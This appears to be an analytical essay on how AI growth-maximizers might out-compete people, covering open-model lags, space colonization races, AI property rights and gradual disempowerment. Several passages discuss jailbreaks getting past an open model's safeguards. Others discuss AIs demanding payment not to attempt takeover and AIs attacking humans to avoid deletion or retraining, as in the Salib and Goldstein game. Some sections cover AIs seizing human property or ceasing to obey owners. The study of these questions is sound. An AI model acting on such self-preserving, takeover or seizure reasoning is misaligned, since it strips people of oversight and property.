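The best evidence on copy lags comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures each open model's lag from the date when a publicly available closed model first reached the same test score. On December 3, 2026, the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. If wealth grew at 100 percent a year, compounded continuously, and lagged by the same amounts, the followers would have 0.78 and 0.62 times the leader's wealth.

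Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on November 4. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. The lag at release has shown no clear trend over the last two years. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 was 130, Kimi K3 was 95 and Ergo was 175.

Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds an average lag of four months since January 2026 on an index that combines many tests. For cybersecurity, Barry estimates six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. According to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, the UK's AI Security Institute put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

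Copies can also come closer to the original in some areas than in others. Developers can make them by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. Kimi K3 scored close to the leading closed models on popular tests, but The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reports that it was far behind in cybersecurity and mathematics, which could be a sign of distillation. Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, thinks distillation helped but was far from the whole explanation. His median guess in July was that the model was six months behind overall, and he expected it to do worse in practice than on tests.

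Mowshowitz also noted that although the lag had shortened, "the months are denser now." The share of wealth depends on *gL*, so a shorter lag doesn't help the follower if growth speeds up proportionally more. If the lag fell from six months to four while growth rose from 100 percent to 200 percent, the follower's ratio would fall from 0.61 to 0.51.

All these figures compare open models with closed models that have been publicly released. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A company that used a model internally for three months before releasing it would be about six months ahead of users of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Test scores also don't show how much money an AI can make. A small difference in scores could be worth a lot in stock trading and almost nothing in bookkeeping.

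### Restricted models and chips

Companies sometimes release a model but limit who can use some of its abilities. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the previous version. Anyone can use Fable, but it blocks many requests related to hacking and biology. Mythos blocks fewer, and most organizations need Anthropic's approval to use it. These limits probably make little difference to a shop or a farm, but they matter more to someone worried about theft, since an attacker with the restricted abilities could threaten other people's property.

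Such restrictions have not lasted long. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated cyberattacks without human help, and gave access only to trusted defenders. About five months later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reported that an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai also had strong abilities of this kind. Simple techniques got past its safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but a US government center also found it to be the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks.

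Copying may take longer in the future. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic's current defenses against distillation cut the data distillers collected by 90 to 99 percent. Anthropic also held back some research skills when it trained the 5.2 models, including the ability to improve the design of language models. This may be a sensible precaution against AI progress that is too fast to control. But a company could train a second version without these limits and keep it for itself, which would give it the ability most useful for extending its lead, and nobody else could rent that ability.

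Governments can lengthen the lag by restricting access to hardware. In October 2022 the United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China, where Moonshot and Z.ai are based. A company with fewer chips may take longer to train each new model and so fall further behind.

Suppose Moonshot releases a model that is 64 days behind and then releases nothing for six months. Just before its next release, it will be about 246 days behind. With a year between releases, it would be about 429 days behind. At 100 percent growth, the longer gap would lower the ratio just before the next release from 0.51 to 0.31.

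Americans could lose from this too. The best open-weight model is Chinese, so anyone who wants to own a leading model instead of renting one depends on Chinese companies to release it. If those companies stopped releasing models and Ergo was the best alternative, these users would be 177 days behind instead of 93.

### Renting and owning

Most people don't need to download a model, because they can rent the best public one on the day it comes out. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens of input and $40 per million tokens of output, where a token is a short piece of text. A small business that uses a few million tokens a month can afford this, so its copy lag is only the time the developer kept the model to itself.

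But owners who rent AI pay part of their returns in fees. Suppose an owner earns 10 percent a year with rented AI and pays a fifth of that return to the AI company. The owner's *r* is then 8 percent, and the other 2 percent goes to the company's shareholders. If those shareholders are growth-maximizers, the fee transfers wealth from the owner to a rival.

Open-weight models limit how much AI companies can charge, because a company that raised its prices too far would lose customers to them. This benefits even people who never use an open-weight model. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, published by Tom's Hardware, reports a finding by Mozilla, the nonprofit behind Firefox, that an open model scored two points below Claude Fable 5 at 30 percent of the price.

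The company would also have little reason to rent out an AI if it could earn more by keeping it to itself, for example by using it to trade on financial markets, than by charging a fee. A provider can also change its terms or cut off a customer, perhaps just when the two become rivals.

Someone who has downloaded a model can keep it but may not be able to run it. Mozilla suggests running Kimi K3 on at least 64 specialized chips, and reports that most people who hold the largest open models cannot run them. The best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top open model, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below. In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that models on consumer hardware matched the leading ones within a year. A full year's lag at 100 percent growth would leave a ratio of 0.37.

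A middle course is to rent computers that can run open models. Many companies offer them, and if one raises its price or turns a customer away, the customer can take the same model to another. The customer still has to accept that open models lag behind the leading ones, and still depends on someone being willing to rent out the chips.

### Returns that rise with size

Large AI companies may improve their models faster because they have more users and revenue. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that companies with closed models could pull ahead by training them directly on user feedback. A company with more users would get more feedback, which would make its model better and attract still more users. Its revenue would also pay for more computing power. A smaller rival that knew how this worked still couldn't copy it, because it wouldn't have the users.

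Investors can benefit from size in a similar way. If investigating a promising young company costs $100,000, that is 1 percent of a $10 million fortune but only 0.01 percent of a $1 billion one. Trammell and Patel cite Piketty's finding that between 1980 and 2010, America's largest university endowments earned unusually high returns, and that returns rose with the size of the endowment. They expect that with AI, people who spend the same amount on investment advice will get equally good advice, but the rich will still be able to spend more.

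Small investors also can't buy shares in many young companies. New firms often grow fastest while they are private, when only their founders, early employees and large investors can own shares. Trammell and Patel report that private firms held 8 percent of American corporate capital in 2000 and now hold 19 percent. They think the increase is mostly because more of a firm's value now lies in technology that outsiders find hard to assess. A large investor can pay experts to examine the technology, while small investors can't and so will offer less for the shares. AI might make such firms easier to value, or make it easier to pool small investors' savings into a large fund.

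Access to investment matters because owning part of the leading company is an alternative to copying it. Someone who owns a thousandth of an AI company has a claim on a thousandth of its profits without needing to run or understand its models. But Trammell and Patel pointed out in 2025 that ordinary savers could not get a direct stake in a startup such as xAI through their retirement accounts.

When a company goes public, small investors can buy its shares and get the same percentage return as a billionaire who buys them on the same day, but they may already have missed most of its growth. Suppose a company is worth $1.5 trillion when it goes public. An investor who bought in when it was worth $15 billion has made about a hundred times the original stake, ignoring any new shares issued in the meantime. For the public to do as well, the company would have to be worth $150 trillion, more than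 the world now produces in a year. The offering price also reflects the growth investors already expect, so the new buyers do better than the market only if the company does better than investors expected.

Trammell and Patel argue that firms go public because the public has money they want. If a few people owned nearly everything, many companies would not take on the costs of a public listing to raise what little money everyone else had. The right time to open these markets to small investors is therefore while those investors still own enough for companies to want their money. Trammell and Patel suggest making it easier for firms to go public, or harder for them to stay private, and letting banks invest savers' deposits more freely.

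## Strategies that people with other values would refuse to copy

A company can know exactly how a rival makes its money, have equally good AI, and still refuse to copy the rival because that would mean cheating customers. Better AI can help people overcome the secrecy, scarce chips and high fees that stop them from copying a method they want to use, but it doesn't help people who reject the method on principle. It may even make their position worse, because it will find more profitable methods of the kind they reject.

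Both problems lower *r* in the share equation. If a growth-maximizer earns 11 percent a year with a method everyone else refuses to use, and the others earn 10 percent, its share rises just as fast as it would if the others didn't know the method.

### Disadvantages that come from the values themselves

In his talk on whether goodness can compete, Carlsmith treats the hard problem as a disadvantage that would remain even if everyone had aligned AI and kept agreements to prevent arms races and other waste that every party would rather avoid. He sets aside that waste and the weakness of human workers, since AIs could do the work for them.

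Locust-like values provide the clearest case of a strategy that others would refuse to copy. Suppose burning up a galaxy would let its owner reach the next one slightly sooner. A utilitarian and a paperclip-maker could agree not to do this, because each has a use for the galaxy. A locust has no other use for it and would refuse the deal. If the utilitarian copied the locust, it would destroy the resources it needs to make anyone happy.

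Carlsmith also gives more ordinary cases. An agent that won't lie, cheat or steal has fewer options than one that will, though it loses little where courts reliably punish fraud. The most competitive way to run an economy might also involve suffering, exploitation or tyranny. Carlsmith thinks the success of liberal democracies over the past hundred years, which some people find reassuring, is weak evidence about the full range of possible political systems.

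Anyone who cares about biological humans has to keep them alive. People need clean air, food and a mild climate, while machines could work in places that would kill a person. Human owners could partly avoid this constraint by putting their factories in deserts or in orbit, but they would still have to protect their fragile bodies.

Some agents may save time and money by caring less about mistakes. An agent that doesn't care what its successors want can skip checking them. Another may never ask whether its strategy causes suffering, even if it would be horrified to learn that it does.

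Christiano also counts recklessness as an exception to strategy-stealing. Suppose a technology adds ten percentage points to its user's yearly return but has a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone. Humans hold 99 percent of all wealth and refuse to use the technology, while an AI with the other 1 percent uses it. After 46 years, there is a 37 percent chance that the AI has killed everyone and a 63 percent chance that it owns half of everything. The humans' refusal does not protect them from the disaster. If the technology could ruin only its user, recklessness would be much less of an advantage, because a reckless owner would sooner or later lose everything.

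Carlsmith admits to choosing the rivals in these examples. For almost any set of values, someone can imagine a competitor with an advantage, but competition may never produce one. Still, Carlsmith sees some pressure toward locust-like values, because nearly every agent wants power as a means to something else, and an agent that starts wanting it for its own sake may do better.

### Expanding first and enjoying later

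Carl Shulman argued in 2012, on the blog Reflective Disequilibrium, that pure expanders would have almost no advantage in space. He imagines two neighboring civilizations that start to colonize an empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill it with people leading rich, happy lives. The Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. The Eudaimonians can behave just like the Locusts until their probes reach the most distant galaxies available, and only then start making people happy.

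The Locusts' and Eudaimonians' probes differ only in the instructions for what to do at the end. Every probe needs AI software, star maps and a library of technology, which might take up billions of gigabytes. Shulman suggests that the extra instructions might add a billionth to that data. Since data storage is a small part of a probe's mass, the extra instructions might slow the probe by one part in a trillion. Over 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would fall a hundredth of a light-year behind the Locusts, or about four days.

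Luck would matter far more than four days. The table shows how large a speed penalty the Eudaimonians could tolerate. It assumes that each side sends one probe at nearly the speed of light to a galaxy 10 billion light-years away, and that accidents along the way randomly shift each arrival time with a standard deviation of 1,000 years.

| Speed penalty | Average delay | Chance of arriving first |
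|---|---|---|
| 1 in a trillion | 4 days | 50% |
| 1 in a billion | 10 years | 50% |
| 1 in 10 million | 1,000 years | 24% |
| 1 in a million | 10,000 years | almost none |

So Shulman's estimate of the penalty could be a thousand times too low without changing the result, but not a million times too low.

The race also has to end, because the expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies away and probes can reach only those within some billions of light-years. In an endless universe, even the smallest penalty would eventually be fatal to the Eudaimonians. After a trillion trillion light-years, they would be a trillion light-years behind and surrounded by Locusts.

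Shulman also expects few Eudaimonian probes to turn into Locusts by accident, because computers can correct copying errors. Suppose a probe keeps three copies of its instructions, and each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of an error at any given point. The chance that two copies are wrong at the same point is then about three in a trillion.

Robin Hanson, who also describes frontier colonists giving up luxuries for speed, commented that the plan could work but would take a lot of foresight and self-control. One reply was that building self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a person who has it. This partly answers the doubt that people would put off enjoying their wealth for so long, since they would have to decide only once, before launch. Shulman adds that few people would want to pay for Locusts. The first probes would be very expensive, and their backers might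 expect scientific knowledge, protection or even materials from nearby stars in return.

### Concerns that cannot wait

Jim Buhler, who researches how competition might shape the values of spacefaring civilizations, accepts that creating happy lives can wait but doubts that preventing suffering can. He compares two groups that value pleasure, only one of which also minds suffering. If the group that minds suffering expects to cause *x* units of it for every 10 units of value it creates, Buhler calls *x*/10 its "disvalue penalty." The other group's penalty is zero, so it has less reason to be careful.

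Some of the suffering could happen during the expansion itself. The most efficient software for running probes might be able to suffer, and a group that refused to use it would expand more slowly. A civilization that wants to avoid terrible wars has to plan for them before it meets another civilization. It also has to protect its values from errors and hackers from the start, because a small change could turn a plan for happy lives into a plan for miserable ones. People who worry about suffering could instead join a less careful group's expansion and argue for caution from within, but Buhler expects the others to push out anyone who slows them down.

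Even a little caution could be a serious disadvantage against a rival. A civilization that spent 1,000 years learning to build probes that can't suffer, while its rival left at once, would have only a 24 percent chance of arriving first at any given galaxy in the table. Without a rival, the same delay would hardly matter, since most of those galaxies will stay within reach for a very long time.

The cautious civilization might recover some of the delay by also using the time to build faster probes. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, calculates that on a journey of a billion light-years, a year's delay is worthwhile if it raises a probe's speed by about a billionth of the speed of light. But a rival could also wait and improve its probes, without using any resources to prevent suffering.

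Buhler is very unsure how strong the effect is. The effect is compatible with Shulman's argument, because selection could weaken the wish to prevent suffering while barely affecting the wish for happy lives. The result might be a universe with a lot of pleasure and too little concern about the pain that came with it.

### Whether burning resources buys speed

Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, gives a mathematical argument that competition would make colonists at the frontier spend their colonies' resources on launching more seeds. Suppose each colony launches *N* seeds, and *A* seeds have to leave for one to survive the journey, on average. The number of colonies then grows in each generation by the factor

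*G* = *N*/*A*

If *G* were above 1 at the leading edge, some colonists could launch earlier or fly farther, accept slower growth in their numbers, and pull ahead to become the new leading edge. This would continue until *G* = 1, when colonists travel at the highest average speed that still lets them replace themselves. A colony that kept some resources for palaces would launch fewer seeds, and at that speed its line would die out. In Hanson's model, however, colonists leave some places unsettled and few stay far behind the frontier, so large regions there could still hold vast unused resources.

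Colonists would also spend heavily on making seeds tougher. Suppose every light-year is equally dangerous and only one seed in a trillion survives a certain journey. If better shielding halves the danger in each light-year, the chance of survival rises to its square root, one in a million. Halving the danger again raises it to one in a thousand.

Hanson assumes that nobody enforces property rights in unclaimed places, since it would be hard to police seeds that travel at a large fraction of the speed of light. His argument also depends on there being many generations. If burning resources lets a type multiply 1 percent more per generation, it outgrows other types by a factor of about 21,000 over 1,000 generations, but by only 2 percent over two. Sandberg considers probes that fly directly to other galaxies and then spread among the stars there, which takes far fewer generations.

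Sandberg also asks how much speed the burning would buy. If a civilization turns a fraction *f* of its resources into probes and the rest into energy to launch them, with perfect efficiency, the probes' speed is

*v* = *c*√(1 − *f*<sup>2</sup>)

where *c* is the speed of light. Burning half of the resources gives 87 percent of the speed of light, burning 90 percent gives 99.5 percent, and burning 99 percent gives 99.995 percent. These gains get smaller and smaller, but tiny differences decide races over billions of light-years, so colonists might keep burning anyway.

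Damage to the probes sets a firmer limit. At very high speeds, a grain of dust hits like a bomb and thin gas acts as a beam of radiation. At about 99.7 percent of the speed of light, a probe shaped like a one-meter cube would get hot enough to melt iron. A long, thin probe could go faster, but it would also have a limit. Once both sides' probes travel at the highest speed they can survive, burning more resources makes neither side faster.

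Reaching that limit would take only a tiny part of what the probes could claim, so Sandberg concludes that settling space need not waste much. It could waste more if a route is so dangerous that a civilization has to send huge numbers of probes for one to get through, or if rivals at the speed limit keep launching more probes to improve their odds.

If neither side has reached the limit on probe speed, the richer group can send the same kinds of probes to the same places faster and arrive first everywhere. This helps people with other values if they start with most of the wealth and are willing to race, but they could still waste their lead. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group uses 80 percent of the solar system's resources to send probes to a place 200 light-years away, which they reach in 240 years. A weaker group, whose probes are initially about two-thirds as fast, first spends some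 years collecting resources from nearby stars, then launches much faster probes that arrive after 214 years. The richer group could have prevented this by also collecting resources from nearby stars first.

### Attack and defense in space

The Eudaimonians can enjoy their galaxies later only if they can keep them. Sandberg suggests that they could threaten to destroy a galaxy's resources rather than let an invader have them. The threat would deter a growth-maximizer, which would lose whatever it had spent on the invasion, but not a locust that wanted the resources used up anyway.

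*Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, an essay by the AI researcher Beren Millidge, argues that attackers would usually use more resources than they could gain. It considers two equally advanced civilizations that each control a galaxy. Rob Wiblin presents the analysis in a 2026 episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast and explains what each of the attacker's weapons could do.

An attacker could combine the energy of many stars into a laser powerful enough to blow up the Earth in a few thousandths of a second. The target would get no warning, because the first sign of the attack would be the beam itself. But an attacker in the Andromeda galaxy would see the Milky Way as it was 2.5 million years ago, and its beam would take another 2.5 million years to arrive. The beam could hit a star or a planet, whose path is predictable, but not a habitat that had changed course at random.

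Missiles could steer toward a moving target, but they are slower than light. One sent from Andromeda at 90 percent of the speed of light would arrive more than 250,000 years after the light from its launch. The defender would only have to push it slightly off course, which takes far less energy than launching it. An invasion fleet would also have to carry fuel for braking, and its exhaust would reveal its position to everyone for thousands of years. Even a fleet that braked by dragging magnetic sails through thin gas would give off visible radiation, according to a passage from Millidge in Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026).

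If this is right, even an AI that wanted only paperclips would make more of them by staying in its own galaxy. Shares of the universe would then depend mostly on who arrived first. But to defend itself well, a civilization would have to scatter its people and machines among billions of moving habitats, which use a star's energy less efficiently than large structures around it would. People who wanted to stay on Earth would be easy to hit in a war, which is the kind of physical fragility that Carlsmith worries about.

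Millidge's analysis makes exceptions for attackers who hate the other side and for defenders who are young or careless. Carlsmith is surprised by how confident people are that defense will win. If attack takes fewer resources than defense, people will have to arm themselves against locusts, and they may not be able to negotiate limits with a rival that loves building weapons.

Some dangers might also destroy attacker and defender alike. Jordan Stone's *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (2025) lists self-replicating machines, strange matter and vacuum decay, which is a hypothetical change in the structure of space that would spread outward and destroy everything in its path. The risk adds up when many independent groups could each start such a disaster. If each of a billion star systems had a one-in-a-trillion chance of starting one every year, the chance of at least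 one within 1,000 years would be about 63 percent, and strong defenses around each system would not help.

### Agreements with growth-maximizers

Locusts refuse to stop burning resources because they want the burning itself. A growth-maximizer wants to end up with more, so it could accept a deal that reduced waste. In Wei Dai's example of a race for a new galaxy, a growth-maximizer, like anyone else, would prefer a peaceful split because racing would waste resources.

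How much an AI would demand in return for not attempting a takeover depends on how averse it is to risk. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* considers an AI that has an even chance of taking over the universe. If the AI values resources in direct proportion to their amount, it will demand at least half of the universe. If the value it places on resources rises only with their square root, a quarter is enough. Forethought thinks payments of about ten cents a day might be enough for some very cautious AIs.

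A growth-maximizer that followed the Kelly rule would be cautious, because it would turn down any gamble that might leave it with nothing. Selection favors owners who follow this rule, so the growth-maximizers most likely to last may also be easier to buy off. This is less reassuring if takeover attempts are rare, because selection might not yet have removed the gamblers.

Such a deal would be harder to keep than to make. A growth-maximizer would break its promise as soon as doing so brought more growth. Sandberg thinks most of the value of the universe's resources lies in the very distant future, so using them too early would waste nearly all of it. Sandberg also notes that nobody can enforce rules on groups that have moved too far apart. The two sides would therefore need to settle the rules before launch, perhaps by building their probes together.

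### Preventing growth-maximizers from arising

For rivals who can't be bought off, Carlsmith considers forbidding the creation of agents with locust-like values, or keeping such agents from growing strong enough to matter. Broader rules would limit space colonization, reproduction, technological progress or military power. Such limits would have to come early, as Hanson (2008) argues about the frontier.

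Carlsmith finds this remedy both useful and frightening, and compares it to the Greek myth of Cronus, who ate his children so that they could not overthrow him. People who argue for control usually imagine a good version, but they may get a tyranny or an incompetent government. Even a well-meaning authority could end learning and experiment by keeping out anyone with a better idea, as an old guild might. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to Torres's warnings about conflict in space, similarly argues that taking such warnings too seriously could delay or prevent human flourishing there.

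A ban might also fail. It would have to work for a very long time, and selection could continue among the officials and AIs that enforced it. The first offenders might be hard to recognize, since an agent could gradually come to want power more and everything else less. No government on Earth could stop growth-maximizers from arising on other worlds. A civilization that had limited its own growth would be weaker if it met them, though Carlsmith's best guess is that life is so rare that nobody else is within reach.

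How much control is worth risking depends partly on how bad a locust world would be. Carlsmith thinks it could be extremely bad, but is not certain. Locusts would have to be intelligent enough to build spaceships and solve new problems, and perhaps any mind that can do this is conscious. Their world might also be as varied as an ecosystem, although ecosystems contain plenty of suffering.

One commenter on the talk put the chance that defense has the advantage in space at about 80 percent, and estimated that doing nothing about locusts would lose about 20 percent of the future's value. On those numbers, a world government that was sure to stop the locusts would still lose more value than it saved, on average, if it had more than a 20 percent chance of becoming a permanent tyranny, assuming that a tyranny would be worth nothing. If the locusts had only a 50 percent chance of arising, that limit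 would fall to 10 percent.

Narrow rules are easier to justify by this standard. A ban on building AIs whose only goal is to expand would leave people free to have children, invent things and settle other planets. Inspecting interstellar probes before launch would also restrict few people, and could catch some dangerous designs while they could still be stopped. But the inspectors would need enough force to stop a powerful owner who refused to cooperate, and everyone else would then depend on how the inspectors used that force.

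## Whether human property would be enforced once AIs hold more force

Few owners could defend their property themselves. A retired teacher keeps a house and some stocks because courts, police and ultimately soldiers would act against anyone who took them. If AIs took over that work, or became stronger than the people who do it, human owners would depend on AIs choosing to protect their property.

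In the share equation, seizures are part of *x*, along with taxes. A seizure may take everything at once, so the yearly chance of one matters. If owners face a 1 percent chance each year of losing everything, their chance of keeping their property for a century is

0.99<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.37

or about 37 percent. With a yearly chance of 0.1 percent they would keep it about 90 percent of the time, and with 5 percent less than 1 percent of the time.

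If human owners' yearly risk of losing their property never falls, they will almost certainly lose it eventually, however small the risk is. If the risk starts at 1 percent and halves every twenty years, they have about a 75 percent chance of never losing it. It therefore matters whether AIs' reasons for respecting human property would grow stronger or weaker over time.

### AIs that fear the precedent

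Assadi's *The case for AI property rights* proposes that AIs should be able to earn wages and own property, which would give them something to lose if property became insecure. Assadi compares human owners to the people of Alaska, whose wealth is roughly $1 trillion, not counting federal property. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to take it all, and they would win a war if Alaska resisted. Assadi thinks they hold back mainly because everyone else would then fear being next and stop working and investing.

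AIs that thought about seizing human wealth would have the same worry. The argument doesn't require AIs to like humans, or humans to have any military strength or anything to sell.

The fear of setting a precedent deters AIs less when there is more to steal. If an AI owns 100 units of wealth and would get 10 more from a division of human property, joining the seizure leaves it with an expected 110(1 − *p*) units, where *p* is the probability that the precedent leads stronger AIs to later take everything it has. It gains only if *p* is below about 9 percent. If its share were 100 units, it would gain whenever *p* was below 50 percent. Humans who owned 99 percent of the world would therefore be a much more tempting target than humans who owned 1 percent.

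Assadi considers three arrangements that AIs might prefer to the present one. In the first, a single AI owns everything. It wouldn't have to worry about other AIs, but it would have to overtake the whole world quickly. In January 2026 Assadi put the chance at 5 to 10 percent for a "software intelligence explosion", in which AIs rapidly improve their own software without needing more chips. If AIs gain power gradually instead, they will spend years working and trading under human property law, and Assadi expects them to keep the system they have come to rely on.

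In the second arrangement, only AIs with superhuman skill at coordination own property. Perfect coordinators could agree to rob everyone else without fearing each other. Assadi doubts that AIs will be perfect coordinators, because they may still hide information and break promises. They could jointly build a "treaty bot" to enforce an agreement, but one of them might secretly add a back door. Better coordination also doesn't always lead to theft. Amazon is far better organized than someone selling ice cream on a beach, and both keep their property.

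The third arrangement, in which AIs respect each other's property but not that of humans, is harder to rule out.

Giving AIs property also has a disadvantage for human owners. As Mowshowitz pointed out, AIs that can own property and reinvest everything may become richer than humans without stealing anything. Humans could still be better off than if they risked having their property seized. If property is secure and humans and AIs earn equal returns, humans who spend 2 percent of their wealth a year fall from 99 percent of all wealth to half in 230 years. If there is instead a 1 percent chance each year that all human property is seized, humans have only a one-in-ten chance of still owning anything by then.

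### From mutual attack to trade

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein 2026) makes a similar proposal, based on a different argument. Under current law, an AI is its owner's property, and the owner may delete or retrain it. An AI with its own goals has reason to prevent this, and humans have reason to stop it from trying. The paper models this conflict as a game, with illustrative numbers, in which each side can either ignore the other or attack, meaning try to disable the other permanently.

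| Before | AIs attack | AIs ignore humans |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AIs 0 |
| Humans ignore AIs | Humans 0, AIs 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Attacking a peaceful opponent yields 5,000 instead of 3,000, and attacking a hostile one yields 1,000 instead of nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have had 3,000 if they had left each other alone. Threats of punishment don't help, because an AI that already expects deletion has nothing more to lose.

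A promise not to delete AIs might not help either. Keeping it requires humans to give something up, so AIs would expect humans to break it when it became inconvenient. The promise can fail even if AIs believe it. If attacking a peaceful opponent were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans would have to give up at least 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile for AIs. That would leave humans with less than the 3,000 they could get by leaving AIs alone.

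Contracts are different because both sides gain from them. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time, and a court could enforce a deal that small. But it couldn't enforce a treaty in which each side promised not to destroy the other, because the winner of a war would control the courts. Salib and Goldstein therefore want AIs to have the right to make contracts, own property and sue anyone who harms them. In their model, each trade is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 trades each side has gained 5,001, more than it could have gained by attacking.

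| After | AIs attack | AIs trade |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AIs 0 |
| Humans trade | Humans 0, AIs 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

Neither side now wants to attack if it expects the other to trade. But a side that expects an attack should still attack, so peace depends on trust. If a future of trade is worth *V* to each side, and the other side will trade with probability *p*, then trading is the better choice when

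*pV* > 5,000*p* + 1,000(1 − *p*)

Each side must be 99.9 percent sure that the other will trade if *V* is 5,001, but only 17 percent sure if *V* is 10,000. Salib and Goldstein think legal rights for AIs would help even if they only showed each side that the other expected to trade.

The result also holds only if the players are patient enough. Salib and Goldstein leave impatience out of the model and remark that adding it would generally just mean more trades were needed. But if each trade is worth 0.1 percent less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3/0.001, or 3,000, and both sides would rather attack. For peace to be worth more than 5,000, the value must fall by less than 0.06 percent from one trade to the next. With one trade a day, the players can discount the future by up to about 20 percent a year. With one trade a year, hardly anyone would be patient enough.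 Fear of attack has the same effect as impatience, because it makes later trades less likely to happen.

*From Conflict to Coexistence*, an essay that builds on the model, notes that treating humanity and AI as two players with two moves simplifies a complex situation. This matters here because Assadi's argument depends on many AIs fearing each other, and the game has only one AI.

Humans must also have something to sell. They could sell land and minerals, but only until they had sold all the AIs wanted. In the long run, the model holds only if human work is worth something to AIs. Salib and Goldstein think it might be, even if AIs do every job better. They imagine an AI that wants only to discover prime numbers. It could use robots to maintain its computers, but the chips controlling the robots could be finding primes instead, so it hires people to do the repairs.

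The argument that trade protects human owners works if the AI is short of chips, which people don't need to survive. If it is short of energy, every human worker uses up some of what it needs, and Salib and Goldstein accept that it would do better to seize the power supply. Trammell and Patel expect human work to make up a tiny part of the automated economy. If they are right, trade would give human owners little protection, and they would have to rely on AIs fearing the precedent that seizing human property would set.

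### Elections as a safeguard

Goldstein and Salib's *Liberalism Forever* (August 2026) defends markets and democracy as the best institutions for the far future. They compare today's pessimists to Karl Marx, who saw real problems in early capitalism but did not foresee how voters and markets would respond to them. Democracies taxed the rich and built welfare states. They expect voters to respond to AI in similar ways that nobody can predict in detail.

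In a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, the rich would like to prevent a revolution by promising to share some of their wealth. The poor don't trust this promise, because the rich could stop paying once the danger had passed. Giving the poor the vote solves this problem, because the right to vote is much harder to withdraw than payments.

If AIs became stronger than humans, a constitution that gave humans lasting political power could make AIs' promises believable in the same way. But in the model, the rich give up power only because the poor might revolt. AIs that had nothing to fear from humans would have no such reason to make or keep a constitutional bargain. Goldstein and Salib think new technology could reduce the threat of revolt by helping governments detect rebels, or increase it by giving ordinary citizens more powerful weapons.

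They also judge institutions by total welfare rather than by who owns what. A future with trillions of rich and happy AIs could count as a success for liberalism even if the human share of wealth had fallen to almost nothing.

### Taking property from humans only

Slave societies protected some people's property while denying others any. In the American South before the Civil War, courts enforced planters' contracts and land titles, but enslaved people had no legal right to own anything. Planters did not conclude that their own land was at risk, because they knew the law favored their race. AIs could similarly distinguish machines from biological humans and deny property rights only to the humans, without fearing for their own property.

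In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, the interviewer Daniel Filan raised a related objection that if humans do nothing useful, AIs could agree to take property only from owners who do no useful work. Assadi replied by imagining three grades of AI. The weakest still work today, but better models will one day make them as useless as humans, and by then they will have savings. A rule that idle owners lose everything would threaten those savings, so the weakest AIs have a reason to oppose it now.

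Filan pointed out that this requires AI progress to continue. Assadi suggested that upgrades might keep older AIs useful, and asked why humans couldn't be upgraded too. Filan thought upgrading humans would be harder, because engineers can inspect and change an AI's mind much more easily than a brain.

Assadi's reply works well against a rule that targets idle owners, but less well against one that targets biological humans, because an obsolete AI can be certain that it isn't human. For the reply to work there, the AI would have to fear that the rule would later be extended to AIs like it. Assadi gives the example of Martin Niemöller, a German pastor who at first supported Hitler and turned against the regime when it began to persecute Christians of Jewish ancestry.

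A line between human and AI property is more likely to move if many holdings are hard to classify. AIs would have trouble telling the two apart if humans and AIs held shares in the same companies, or if some owners were computer emulations of human brains. Seizing the human part of a jointly owned power company would alarm its AI shareholders and could disrupt their business. Human owners would therefore be safer holding their wealth in companies that AIs also own than in separate human estates.

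Assadi also argues that the world could divide in many ways other than AIs against humans, and that coalitions of both are just as possible. Denying AIs all property would make the division between AIs and humans more obvious, much as slavery did between slaves and free people, whom slaves killed indiscriminately in some revolts. Assadi accepts that expropriation would be more likely if a separate and much stronger society of AIs suddenly confronted humans, as British settlers confronted the Tasmanians.

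### Owners whom nobody needs

Beren Millidge thinks defenders would have the advantage in space, but he is less hopeful about human owners on Earth. He compares them to an aristocracy that no longer does anything useful. They would rely on AIs to run their companies, guard their houses and settle their disputes. The AIs could stop carrying out orders without needing to rebel, since the owners would have no means of making them obey.

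*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), applies a similar idea to governments. Today a state needs its citizens' work and the taxes they pay on it, so it has a reason to listen to them. A state that got most of its revenue from taxing AI profits would have much less reason to do so. It might keep people from starving, but AIs would make more and more economic decisions, and markets might come to serve AIs' purposes more than people's.

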